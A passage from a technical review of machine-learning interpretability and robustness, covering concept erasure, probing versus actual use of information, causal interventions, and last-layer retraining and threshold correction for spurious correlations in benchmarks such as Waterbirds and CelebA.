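| Layer edited | Number erased at the noun | Number erased at the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 5 | 29 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
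| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions from these layers lowered accuracy by at most a point. The pattern fits the idea that BERT moves grammatical number from the noun to the verb's position over the first eight layers and then uses it there. Lasri and colleagues found further support for this by blocking attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when they stopped the verb's position from attending to the noun, and by up to 40 when they stopped every position from doing so, which suggests that much of the information travels through other words.

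A probe alone would have missed this, because it could read the noun's number almost perfectly from every layer, including the last four, where erasing it had no effect on the task. BERT also encodes number along different directions for nouns and verbs. An eraser fitted to verbs did no harm at the noun, nor did one fitted to nouns at the hidden verb. Yet a single probe trained on both kinds of word could read number from either. When Lasri and colleagues built an eraser from such probes, it had little effect at the hidden verb. A probe can therefore find an encoding that the model does not use, even when the model clearly uses the property.

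### Erasure in closed form

Nullspace projection can remove dozens of directions to hide a property with two values. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single projection along the difference between the two groups' means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection. It also changed the similarities between other words less.

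*LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact formula for the smallest edit that does this. The edit makes the covariance between each feature and the property zero. If the property has two values, both groups then have the same average features, so any linear score a · h + b has the same average, s̄, in both groups. If the loss is convex, as in logistic regression, the average loss within each group is at least the loss at that group's average score. A linear classifier therefore cannot have a lower expected loss than one that ignores the features and always outputs s̄.

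The eraser that meets this condition with the least expected squared change to the features, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it, is

g(h) = h − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{+1/2} (h − μ)

μ is the mean of the features and Σ is their covariance matrix. Reading from the right, the formula centres the features, rescales them to be uncorrelated with equal variance, uses P to pick out the part that covaries with the property, undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result. For a two-valued property, P covers at most one direction. The eraser needs labels only for fitting. If every example's label is available, it is enough to shift each group so that its mean equals the overall mean, which is an even smaller edit.

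The guarantee covers only convex losses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking examples when the group means are equal. A linear classifier can also still be accurate. Suppose one group has a score of −1 three-quarters of the time and 3 otherwise, while the other has 1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both average zero, so logistic regression gains nothing from the score, yet a threshold at zero classifies 75% of the examples correctly. Other erasers target prediction directly. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes one of them, RLACE, as a game between a linear predictor that tries to recover the property and a projection that tries to prevent it.

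### Removing too much or too little

An eraser can remove properties that correlate with its target. In the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds make up 85% of the images with water backgrounds and under 2% of those with land backgrounds. The difference between the average features of the two backgrounds therefore includes most of the difference between the two kinds of bird. An eraser fitted to these images would remove much of the information about the kind of bird along with the background, so a drop in accuracy would be weak evidence that the model relied on the background.

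Fitting the eraser to the validation set, where waterbirds make up 22% of the images on each background, would largely avoid the problem. Someone could then apply it to the test features, keep the original head and see whether the head's errors on mismatched backgrounds disappear. For properties that nobody can balance, the main safeguards are Elazar and colleagues' controls and cross-checks like the one between nouns and verbs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also describes SPLINCE, which hides a property while preserving the features' covariance with the task label. This protects useful information, but it may weaken a test of reliance, because the original head may have relied on the property through that covariance.

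The opposite worry is that linear erasers leave nonlinear traces behind. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers had evidently recovered most of the information from what remained. *Shielded Representations* (2023) partly addresses this with an eraser that uses the gradients of a nonlinear probe instead of the weights of a linear one, but it can remove only what that probe finds. The problem matters less at the last layer because the original head is linear, though the example with a threshold at zero shows that a linear head may still give different answers for two groups with equal means.

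Erasure may also have no effect even when the model needs the information. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues used a form of inference whose answer depends only on two known features: how two nouns are related, and whether the rest of the sentence allows the more general noun to replace the more specific one. For example, "some dogs bark" implies "some animals bark", but "no dogs bark" does not imply "no animals bark". A version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, got 79.8% of these inferences right.

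Erasing either feature changed the model's accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, and erasing both together changed it by 0.3 points. Rozanova and colleagues then erased the correct answer itself. A probe's accuracy on the answer fell from 78% to 41%, but the model's accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. In a second model, the same erasure lowered the model's accuracy by 16.5 points.

They suspect that the features hold many redundant copies of the information and that the eraser removed too few directions to matter. They also describe the final classification layer as linear, but a linear head that still gets 78% right proves that a linear classifier can read the answer from the edited features. Either the probes missed directions that the head used, or the head was not purely linear. In both cases, a null result after erasure is weak evidence that a model does not use a property, which weakens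 the conclusion about phrase boundaries in BERT.

Rozanova and colleagues propose the reverse test, which keeps only the directions that the probes found and removes the rest. When they kept the directions for the relation between the nouns, the model's accuracy rose much faster than it did with random directions. The rise was not clearly faster for the other feature. Random controls need many repetitions, because keeping as few as three random directions sometimes restored the original accuracy and sometimes left accuracy far below it.

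### How the rest of the network responds

An edited representation may be unlike any that the network produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, examined three common ways of editing hidden states and found that each moved the states away from their natural distribution. For example, if natural states fill a circle of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one state with the second coordinate of another can give a point outside the circle, r√2 from its centre.

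Grant and colleagues built a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three hidden units is active. On natural inputs, the first two units detect class A and the third never responds. They added the average difference between the classes to an example of class B. The network switched to class A, as expected, but only because the edit had activated the third unit. Someone looking only at the output would conclude that the average difference shows how the network recognises class A, even though natural examples never activate that unit.

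An edit does not harm the output if later layers cancel it, and an eraser that changes the features as little as possible reduces the risk of harm. Editing the last layer also reduces this risk, because a linear head has no hidden units that an unusual state could activate. Grant and colleagues also tried a training penalty that keeps edited states close to the average of natural states with the same property values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced divergence from natural states without making the edits less effective, but they caution that it does not guarantee unnatural routes stay inactive.

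Later layers can also hide the effect of an edit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter language model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how the score of the model's preferred answer changed. Often a later attention layer then contributed more to that score, and layers that normally reduce it reduced it less. When the edited layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, cannot be the cause, because the model was trained without it.

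The effect may therefore be small because the network has a backup, even if it normally uses what the researcher removed. McGrath and colleagues distinguish this case from one in which the network doesn't use the removed part by measuring both the direct effect, in which every later layer keeps its original output, and the total effect, in which the later layers can respond. The word "reliance" is also ambiguous, because a network with a perfect backup may use a part on every ordinary input without needing it. This ambiguity disappears at the last layer because no layers follow that could compensate.

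### The same problem in neuroscience

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Ritchie and colleagues (2019), among others, for the point that researchers may be able to decode a variable from brain activity even if it has no role in producing behaviour. It also describes a study in which Grootswagers and colleagues (2018) could decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. The paper makes the distinction between represented and used information one of its principles for research on artificial networks, and cites Ravichander's and Elazar's experiments in support.

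Hu and colleagues add that showing an effect does not establish what the affected part does. When researchers briefly silence one brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing breaks down immediately. After permanent damage to the same region, the birds recover their song. The sudden silencing had disrupted circuits further along, so its immediate effect exaggerated the region's contribution. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating beforehand what a component is supposed to do, then predicting which later quantities should change under an intervention and which should stay the same.

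## Whether the gain comes from the new head or from the new data

DFR changes the data as well as the head, so its gain could come from retraining the head from scratch, from using unseen examples or from balancing the groups. If retraining from scratch on the same kind of data were enough, the old head must have been a poor fit even for that data. But if the gain comes from balancing the groups, the old head may have been a reasonable fit to its training data, where the spurious feature really did predict the label.

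### A supposed free lunch

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) tested how balanced the data for training a new head must be. On CelebA, they started with 92 held-out images from each of the four groups, then replaced more and more of the blond men with blond women. Worst-group accuracy was 88.7% with all 92 blond men, 78.2% with 23 and 61.1% with about two. The original networks scored 44.1%, so a new head helped even when its training data contained almost no blond men.

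This suggested a way to improve a network without extra data or group labels. LaBonte and colleagues trained one set of networks on all the training data. They trained another set on a random 95% and fitted new heads to the remaining 5%. They balanced the classes throughout by drawing each class equally often, but left the groups within each class imbalanced. These are the worst-group accuracies:

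| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network on all the data | 72.6% | 66.3% | 60.2% | 67.4% |
| Network on 95%, new head on 5% | 72.4% | 74.1% | 80.7% | 64.4% |

LaBonte and colleagues called the gains a "free lunch" and left them unexplained, since the two parts of the data were equally imbalanced. They counted Waterbirds as a success too, but these figures show no gain there. Another of their tables gives 77.4% for the new head on Waterbirds, the best result from four ways of splitting the data.

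They also fitted new heads to the networks' original training data, again with balanced classes. Worst-group accuracy changed by less than two points on every dataset. A new head alone was therefore not enough to produce the gain, at least with the short retraining they used.

### Giving more weight to the old head's mistakes

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, also retrained heads on data with the same imbalance as the training set. Their method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), trains a network on 80% of the training data and refits its head on the other 20%. The refitting gives more weight to examples that the original network gets wrong, because many of them come from the minority groups.

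Let p̂ᵢ be the probability that the original network gives to the correct label of held-out example i. The weight of that example is

μᵢ = β_{yᵢ} exp(−γ p̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ β_{yⱼ} exp(−γ p̂ⱼ)

Here β_y is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class y, and γ controls how strongly the method favours mistakes. With γ = 4.4, an example whose correct label had a probability of 5% gets about 52 times the weight of one from the same class at 95%. With γ = 0, only the class correction remains. The new head minimises

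Σᵢ μᵢ ℓᵢ + λ ‖φ − φ̂‖²

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, φ is the new head's weights and φ̂ is the old head's. The second term pulls the new head towards the old one, so unless λ is zero, AFR doesn't make a fully fresh start.

On Waterbirds, the four groups' shares of the training images range from 1% to 73%. At γ = 4.4, their shares of the total weight ranged from 15% to 31%, not far from the 25% that would balance them. AFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% without using group labels to fit the head, but used them to choose γ and λ.

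On CelebA, no value of γ balanced the groups. The group with the second-lowest accuracy is 14 times as large as the group with the lowest, so it received most of the extra weight. AFR scored 82.0%, while weights that balanced the groups exactly, which require group labels, raised this to as much as 86%. Qiu and colleagues also trained a neural network to choose the weights from the original predictions and the class labels, but it couldn't balance the groups either. Across the two datasets, AFR therefore did better where it balanced the groups better.

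### Neural collapse as a possible explanation

Hill and colleagues, including LaBonte and Muthukumar, tried to explain the free lunch. They presented their findings at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 and published the full paper that December. Their first hypothesis combined two known phenomena, neural collapse and gradient descent's tendency towards wide margins.

In neural collapse, the features of all training examples in a class converge towards the class average late in training. On Waterbirds, the average for waterbirds would mostly reflect waterbirds on water, so a head that separates the two class averages would partly separate backgrounds. Earlier work had found that collapse does not extend to unseen data, so the groups would be spread out in the held-out examples used to fit a new head. Gradient descent would then move that head towards the boundary with the widest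 margin, which under certain conditions also has the best worst-group accuracy.

To test the first part, Hill and colleagues measured

NC₁ = (1/K) tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

K is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of features around their own class's average, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average. ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which is used in place of the inverse when a matrix has none, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. NC₁ measures the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, and it would be zero under complete collapse.

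Calculating the trace in NC₁ exactly needs about 150 GiB of memory for a ResNet-50 with 100,352 features per image. Estimating it with random vectors took 2.3 MiB. On all four benchmarks, NC₁ fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant. It did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual training. Its values on training and held-out data were similar, within a factor of ten.

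The figure of 100,352 is 49 times the number of features that the head receives, so Hill and colleagues probably measured the features before the network averages them over a 7 × 7 grid of image positions. The averaged features could collapse even if the features at individual positions did not, so the measurement does not completely rule out the hypothesis.

The wide-margin part was no better supported. A group's smallest margin on held-out data was only weakly related to its test accuracy, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.46 to 0.53 on CelebA and about zero on CivilComments. The widest-margin solution also can't explain how new heads behave in practice, because the heads don't reach it in any realistic amount of training.

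### Varying the balance in both stages

Hill and colleagues then tested the simpler explanation that new heads do better because their data are better balanced. They set the group ratio, the number of minority examples divided by the number of majority examples, to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0 in the first stage, which trains the network, and separately in the second, which fits the new head. They balanced the classes by discarding examples and kept the amount of data in each stage constant. To make the comparison fair, they also trained the networks without new heads on the data reserved for the second stage. On Waterbirds, those data came from the training set rather than the better-balanced validation set.

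Retraining the head clearly beat ordinary training only when the head's data had a higher group ratio than the network's training data. When the head's data had a lower ratio, the new head did worse than the original head. At equal ratios, retraining brought no general improvement. Hill and colleagues found the same pattern on the two image datasets with a Swin Transformer, a different type of image network.

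They also report how closely worst-group accuracy with a new head followed that of ordinary training. The average correlation was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, about 0.80 on MultiNLI and about 0.74 on CelebA, where one of the five coefficients was only 0.35. These correlations are only indirect evidence of where the gain comes from. Each was computed with the new head's group ratio fixed and the network's varying, so it shows that the two accuracies rise together as the first stage becomes more balanced. It doesn't isolate the effect of balancing the head's data, and it would be the same whether the new head's accuracy rose by one point or by thirty. Whether retraining helped or hurt depended on which stage had the better balance, and this is better evidence than the correlations.

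The result also held when the benchmarks kept their natural group sizes. Without class balancing in either stage, new heads scored below ordinary training or within one standard deviation of it on all four datasets.

Balancing the classes often makes the groups more balanced too. In CelebA's training set, blond men make up 0.9% of all images but 5.7% of the blond ones, so giving both classes equal weight raises their share to 2.9%. AFR with γ = 0 weights the classes equally, and larger values of γ balance the groups further. Hill and colleagues conclude that AFR and class-balanced retraining succeed mainly by balancing the groups implicitly.

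LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes in both stages, so the free lunch needs a further explanation. Hill and colleagues point out that drawing rare classes more often while training a whole network on CelebA or CivilComments can badly reduce worst-group accuracy, so the new head may have looked good partly because the baseline was unusually weak. Hill and colleagues attribute this weakness to how the whole network trains and not to the class distribution itself, so a linear head on frozen features avoids it.

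The same class balancing may also work better on held-out data because a network makes hardly any errors on its training examples, so upweighting some of them barely changes the gradient. This would explain why LaBonte and colleagues gained almost nothing by fitting new heads to data the network had already seen.

Which examples the head learns from can evidently matter as much as how many come from each group. LaBonte and colleagues also adjusted old heads using small held-out sets chosen in different ways. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84% with a set containing only 2% blond men and 85% with a set containing 25%. On CivilComments, it was 64% with a set in which 51% of the comments came from the worst group, but 79% with a set in which 24% did. The set that gave 64% consisted of comments that the network had misclassified, and the adjusted head still got less than 1% of them right.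 Some of those comments may have been mislabelled, or impossible to classify correctly with the frozen features.

### What the result implies about the features

Because balanced data matter to the gain, the case that the old head was badly fitted is weaker. If a new head trained on similarly imbalanced data makes the same mistakes, they come from what training on those data rewards.

But the same experiments support the claim that the features were adequate. Hill and colleagues found that a new head fitted at a given group ratio performed much like a whole network trained at that ratio, most clearly on CivilComments. So a head fitted on balanced data can come close to a network trained entirely on balanced data, even when its features were learned from imbalanced data. If imbalanced training had badly damaged the features, balancing only the head's data should have left a large gap between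 the two.

The class-balancing experiments support the same conclusion. On CelebA, networks trained with larger weights on the rare class had very poor worst-group accuracy, but new heads trained with class balancing raised it to within one standard deviation of the best ordinarily trained networks. Three combinations of methods on CelebA and CivilComments beat every ordinarily trained network by at least one standard deviation. But on MultiNLI, ordinary training did better than any of the new heads trained with class balancing.

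These results concern pretrained networks whose first-stage data always contained some exceptions to the spurious correlation. They don't extend to cases like Dominoes with a perfect correlation, where even a head trained on balanced data recovered little of the difference between cars and trucks.

### How the scale of features affects a head

A linear head's behaviour can depend on how the features are scaled, even when the features and the data are fixed. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) trace this to the ℓ2 penalty, which favours directions in which the features vary a lot.

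Suppose the background produces values of about +10 and −10 along one direction, while the bird produces +1 and −1 along another. To contribute one unit to the score, the background needs a weight of 0.1 and the bird a weight of 1. The squared weights are 0.01 and 1, so using the bird costs 100 times as much. In general, if vⱼ is the strength of direction j in the score and λⱼ is the variance of the features along it, the penalty is proportional to

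Σⱼ vⱼ² / λⱼ

A head penalised for the sum of its squared weights tends to use a high-variance direction even when a low-variance one separates the classes more reliably. The widest-margin classifier has the same tendency because it minimises the same sum, subject to classifying every training example correctly by a fixed margin.

Whitening removes this preference. It centres the features, rotates them until they are uncorrelated, and divides each one by its standard deviation, so that every λⱼ becomes 1. Standardising each original feature to unit variance, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, is not enough, because many correlated features can still add up to one high-variance direction. Whitening changes which linear head the fitting procedure produces, but it adds no information, since any linear head on the whitened features corresponds to one on the original features.

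Holstege and colleagues tested linear classifiers on simulated data in which a spurious feature with a large scale matched the label 90% of the time. An ordinary classifier used that feature for most examples and fit the exceptions by memorising random noise in the other features, which didn't help on new data. After whitening, the classifier relied mostly on the core feature, and its worst-group accuracy was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise features than examples.

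They then fitted class-balanced heads to the final features of networks trained on three benchmarks. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over unprocessed features and by 23.6 points over standardised ones. It also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI, where the spurious feature may not correspond to a high-variance direction. Whitening relies on the spurious features varying most, so it could do harm when the core features vary most.

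When Holstege and colleagues added whitening to DFR and AFR, both methods improved on Waterbirds but not significantly on the other two datasets. So on Waterbirds, balancing the groups had not removed the effect of feature scale. Someone comparing an original head with a new one could easily mistake this effect for a difference in what the features encode, especially if only the new head used rescaled features.

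### Comparing three heads on the same features

To separate the effect of the new head from that of the new data, a researcher needs a third head, fitted from scratch to held-out examples with the original imbalance. If A is worst-group accuracy, the total gain then splits into two parts:

A(balanced) − A(original) = [A(same distribution) − A(original)] + [A(balanced) − A(same distribution)]

The first bracketed term is the effect of refitting the head on unseen data, and the second is the effect of balancing the data. The split is fair only if the two new heads use the same scaling, penalty and optimiser, and ideally the same number of examples. A fourth head, fitted to the original training examples, would show how much of the first term comes from using unseen data.

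LaBonte and colleagues' results come close to providing this comparison. All the heads below use features from networks trained without any balancing, and the figures are worst-group accuracies:

| Head | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.4% | 44.1% | 63.8% | 67.4% |
| New, held-out data as they are | 87.5% | 45.4% | 54.7% | 64.5% |
| New, groups balanced | 90.4% | 88.7% | 76.1% | 68.3% |

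The evidence is clearest on CelebA, where the balanced head gained 44.6 points over the original. Refitting on the original distribution accounts for only 1.3 of those points. More data can't explain the rest, because the balanced head was trained on 368 images and the imbalanced one on 9,934.

On CivilComments, the head fitted to the original distribution did worse than the old head, but results varied by about 6 points between runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. On MultiNLI, refitting to the original distribution lost 2.9 points and balancing the data gained 3.8, though differences this small could partly be noise. Comparing only the old and balanced heads would miss both effects because they nearly cancel.

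On Waterbirds, a new head brought no clear gain when Hill and colleagues took the held-out images from the training set, with its original imbalance. The Waterbirds column seems to show the opposite, with 15 of the 18 points coming from a new head. But the held-out images for that column came from the validation set, which has balanced backgrounds, so the second row is not a same-distribution control for Waterbirds.

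## Whether the information was ignored, outweighed or lost at the threshold

When a new head recovers information that the original network's answers did not show, the old head may have given that information no weight, or some weight but less than it gave to something else. Or the old head's scores may have separated the classes well, but the threshold for turning scores into a choice was in the wrong place. A new head can correct the wrong answers in all three cases.

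### Three heads on the same two features

Suppose a network has only two features, a core feature c and a spurious feature s, each equal to +1 or −1. The label is c, and the head predicts it from the sign of the score ac + bs. In Waterbirds, c would be the type of bird and s the background. The two features agree in majority examples and disagree in minority examples.

Multiplying the score by the label gives a margin, which is positive when the prediction is right. It is a + b for majority examples and a − b for minority ones. The table gives the margins for three heads, before and after erasing a feature by setting it to zero:

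| Head (a, b) | Majority margin | Minority margin | Both margins with c erased | Both margins with s erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 and −1.0 | 0 and 0 |
| (0.4, 1) | 1.4 | −0.6 | 1.0 and −1.0 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| (1, 0.4) | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 and −0.4 | 1.0 and 1.0 |

Heads (0, 1) and (0.4, 1) are both right on every majority example and wrong on every minority one. Replacing either with a new head, fitted on balanced data by penalised logistic regression, raises worst-group accuracy from 0% to 100%. The new head gives c a positive weight and s none. The old head plays no part in the fit, so the result is the same whether its weight on c was 0 or 0.4. Full recovery therefore doesn't show that the information was unused, since the second head did use c, which made it more confident when it was right and less confident when it was wrong.

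Accuracy after erasure does not separate these two heads either, because erasing c changes neither head's predictions. It does lower the majority margin for head (0.4, 1) from 1.4 to 1.0, which reduces the probability of the correct label from 80% to 73%, while the scores for head (0, 1) stay the same. A test that counts only changed predictions would therefore not detect the first head's reliance on c.

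Erasing s is more revealing, because head (0, 1) then gives every example a score of zero, while head (0.4, 1) classifies every example correctly. The earlier test of birds on grey backgrounds works the same way. It assumes that the blank replacement is neutral, which isn't always true. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that in the Dominoes images, a network may treat an empty top half as a one, because a handwritten one has fewer white pixels than a zero.

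Head (1, 0.4) makes no errors, and erasing s would not change any of its predictions. But it still uses s, since its margin is 1.4 when the features agree and only 0.6 when they disagree. If a blurry photograph reduced the core feature from 1 to 0.3, this head would get the minority example wrong, because 0.3 − 0.4 is negative. So a classifier can have perfect worst-group accuracy and still use the background.

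### Components that cannot affect the choice

For a linear head, there is an exact way to find the part of the features that it cannot use. A classifier's choice and its softmax probabilities depend only on differences between scores. The difference between classes i and j is

(wᵢ − wⱼ) · h + bᵢ − bⱼ

where wᵢ is the head's row of weights for class i and h is the feature vector. Any component of h that is orthogonal to every difference wᵢ − wⱼ adds zero to all of these comparisons. With K classes, the differences span at most K − 1 dimensions. A two-class head on a ResNet-50 therefore responds to a single direction among 2,048, and changes in the other 2,047 dimensions have no effect on its output. Anyone who has the weights can calculate this split without training a probe.

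If a property changes only the component orthogonal to the head, the head ignored it. A probe that reads the property from that component does not establish this, because the property may also change the component the head uses. For example, the head (0.4, 1) is orthogonal to (1, −0.4), so the component it cannot use is proportional to c − 0.4s, which always has the same sign as c. A probe limited to that component would read c perfectly, even though switching c from −1 to +1 also raises the head's score by 0.8.

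### When the background outweighs the bird

On Waterbirds, the network's scores suggest that it used the bird. Its score for a full image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which Kirichenko and colleagues call logit additivity (a logit is a score before softmax). They also found that each partial score correlated with the full one. The network therefore behaved roughly like the head ac + bs, with the bird and the background contributing almost separately.

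The scores for birds alone correlated with the scores for full images, which would not have happened if the network had ignored the bird. The background cannot explain this correlation, because the test set is balanced and the bird and background scores were therefore uncorrelated with each other.

The bird's score had the higher correlation with the full score. In the two-feature example with balanced data, the correlation is a/√(a² + b²) for the core feature and b/√(a² + b²) for the spurious one. Head (0.4, 1) would give 0.37 for the bird and 0.93 for the background, and head (1, 0.4) would give the reverse. By this measure, the Waterbirds network is more like head (1, 0.4), except that the strength of each contribution varies from image to image. Its accuracy of about 74% in the worst group also fits this, since head (0.4, 1) would score zero there. On most of the hard images, the bird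 outweighed the background. The errors would come from images with an indistinct bird or an unusually strong background.

So "outweighed" describes these errors better than "ignored". But the evidence comes from scatter plots for composite images, and the contributions may not add up as neatly in ordinary photographs, where objects and their surroundings overlap and share lighting.

### Repair by moving the threshold

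If the old scores still carry information about the core feature, some of it should be recoverable without fitting new weights. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, tested this on networks with far more parameters than training examples. After ordinary training, they found that the score distributions for different subgroups were consistently shifted relative to one another. Their correction leaves the scores unchanged but compares each one with a threshold t_a that depends on the spurious attribute a, such as the background. They choose the thresholds using validation data.

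The two-feature example shows why threshold correction can work. With head (0.4, 1), examples with s = +1 score 1.4 if c is +1 and 0.6 if c is −1, so a threshold of 1 separates them. Examples with s = −1 score −0.6 and −1.4, so a threshold of −1 separates them. Using both thresholds raises accuracy to 100% in every group. With head (0, 1), both kinds of bird have the same score on a given background, so no threshold can separate them. Threshold correction therefore distinguishes a head in which the background outweighed the core feature from one that ignored the core feature, which retraining cannot do.

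The method needs the attribute of every test image. If someone reads the background from the features and subtracts it, the corrected score is 0.4c + s − s = 0.4c, which amounts to a new head with weights (0.4, 0). But all of the corrected classifier's information about the bird still comes from the old score.

Menon and colleagues report that threshold correction and retraining the last layer were both competitive with methods that change how the whole network trains. They conclude that ordinary training produces reasonable scores as well as reasonable representations, but they claim this only for certain settings.

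An even simpler repair uses the same adjustment for every image. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, multiply each class's prediction score by a fixed factor and then choose the largest. With two classes and scores that are probabilities, this is the same as moving one threshold. They pick the factors on validation data with group labels. These are the worst-group accuracies on CelebA for a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50:

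| Training | Original | One factor per class | Factors chosen per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.5% | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Group DRO | 88.4% | 89.7% | 90.0% |

Group DRO was 54 points ahead of ordinary training before rescaling, but only 7 points ahead after rescaling with one factor per class. Much of its apparent advantage on this dataset therefore came from where it placed the threshold between the classes. The last column shows a refinement that sorts the images into 20 clusters by their features and chooses separate factors for each cluster. This resembles a threshold that depends on the attribute, but it uses the features for information that the scores may lack.

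A single threshold could not fix head (0.4, 1). In order of score, its four groups have the labels −1, +1, −1 and +1, so any threshold misclassifies at least one whole group. CelebA is probably easier because the worst errors are in one direction. The network too often classifies blond men as not blond, and lowering the threshold for "blond" corrects many of these errors but reduces accuracy in groups where it was high. Seo and Han also report an average accuracy of 95.8% after rescaling, but they chose the scaling factor for that figure separately, so it doesn't describe the classifier that scored 82.8% in its worst group.

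Given these results, DFR's gain on CelebA, from 46.9% to 88.3% with a ResNet-50, is weak evidence that the old head lacked a useful direction for hair colour. A new head can change thousands of weights, but changing two numbers improved the smaller network by a similar amount.

Repairs that use no labels for the spurious feature recover less accuracy. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a correction applied only when the network classifies an image, without changing any of its weights. It raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA, well below what DFR achieves with group labels.

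### A wrong choice can come from informative scores

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, state the general point in terms of information. Let Z be the correct answer, R the model's last hidden state, S the scores of the candidate answers and Ẑ the candidate with the highest score. The model computes S from R and Ẑ from S, and neither step can add information about Z. Writing H for the uncertainty that remains, as before,

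H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

The difference H(Z | S) − H(Z | R) is the information about Z that the head does not pass into the scores, and H(Z | Ẑ) − H(Z | S) is the information lost when the model keeps only its top choice. Researchers who compare a probe's accuracy with that of the model's answers are comparing R with Ẑ, so they measure the two losses together.

Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, Z = 0 and Z = 1. The hidden state is simply Z, and the scores for the two answers are

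S = (0, Z − 2)

The second score is −2 or −1, always below the first, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. The scores still contain all the information about Z, because the second score alone determines Z, and adding 1.5 to it would make every choice correct. The whole bit is lost when the model picks the answer with the higher score. A probe on the hidden state is right on every one of the model's errors, but this doesn't show that the head discarded the answer.

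The same calculation applies to the two heads that fail on every minority example. On balanced data, the score from head (0, 1) leaves a full bit of uncertainty about c, so all the information about c is lost before the model takes the score's sign. Head (0.4, 1) gives each of the four groups a different score, so the score determines c exactly and no information is lost until the model takes the sign. Real features are noisy, so the groups' scores overlap, and a head in which another feature outweighs the core feature will usually lose some information both in computing the score and in taking its sign.

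One way to test whether the head loses information is to fit one decoder to the hidden state and another to the candidate scores, then compare their losses on the same unseen examples. If the scores keep all the relevant information in the hidden state, the best possible decoder of each will have the same loss.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this with Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with public copies saved during pretraining. Each prompt assigned one-word tasks to six names, added distracting words and then asked for the task of one name. The answers came from a pool of 25 words. The researchers worded the prompts differently in the training, validation and test sets. The table covers only test prompts that the model got wrong:

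| Training step | Wrong answers | State decoder's accuracy | Score decoder's accuracy | Advantage of state decoder in log loss (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 232 | 4.7% | 2.6% | −1.811 (−2.053 to −1.564) |
| 143,000 | 193 | 14.0% | 18.1% | −0.007 (−0.179 to 0.162) |

A negative advantage favours the scores. Early in training, the decoder on the scores had the lower loss, but by the end there was no detectable difference. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the head discarded the answer. It isn't good evidence that the head kept it either, because two poor decoders can tie even when the hidden state contains more information than the scores. Guessing one of the six tasks in the prompt would be right about 17% of the time, so neither decoder clearly learned to find the correct one. Each had only 20 training examples per answer and was tested on new wording.

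The raw scores suggest that some late errors were near misses. The correct word ranked second in 12 of the 232 early errors and 43 of the 193 late ones, and the median gap between its score and the top score fell from 2.9 to 1.6. But the correct word ranked below second in more than three-quarters of the late errors, so a small adjustment would not correct most of them.

In a separate set of 400 prompts at the final checkpoint, a probe identified the right word in 225 of the model's 272 errors. In 78 of those, the model gave the right word a probability of at least one in six, the level it would have if all six words were equally likely. In the other 147 the probability was lower, though a decoder might still have found the answer in the full pattern of scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested six models on following a variable through a Python program. A probe often found the right value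 when the model's answer was wrong, but it did not beat the model's own scores in any of the six.

They also pushed the hidden state at an earlier layer away from the model's answer and towards the probe's. With the final version of Pythia-1.4B, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, while an equally large push in a random direction corrected 21. The later layers evidently respond to the direction, unlike head (0, 1), whose score would not change with any push along c. But the push was half as long as the hidden state, and a response to such a large edit does not show that the model uses the direction when nobody intervenes.

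### Both kinds of loss in speech models

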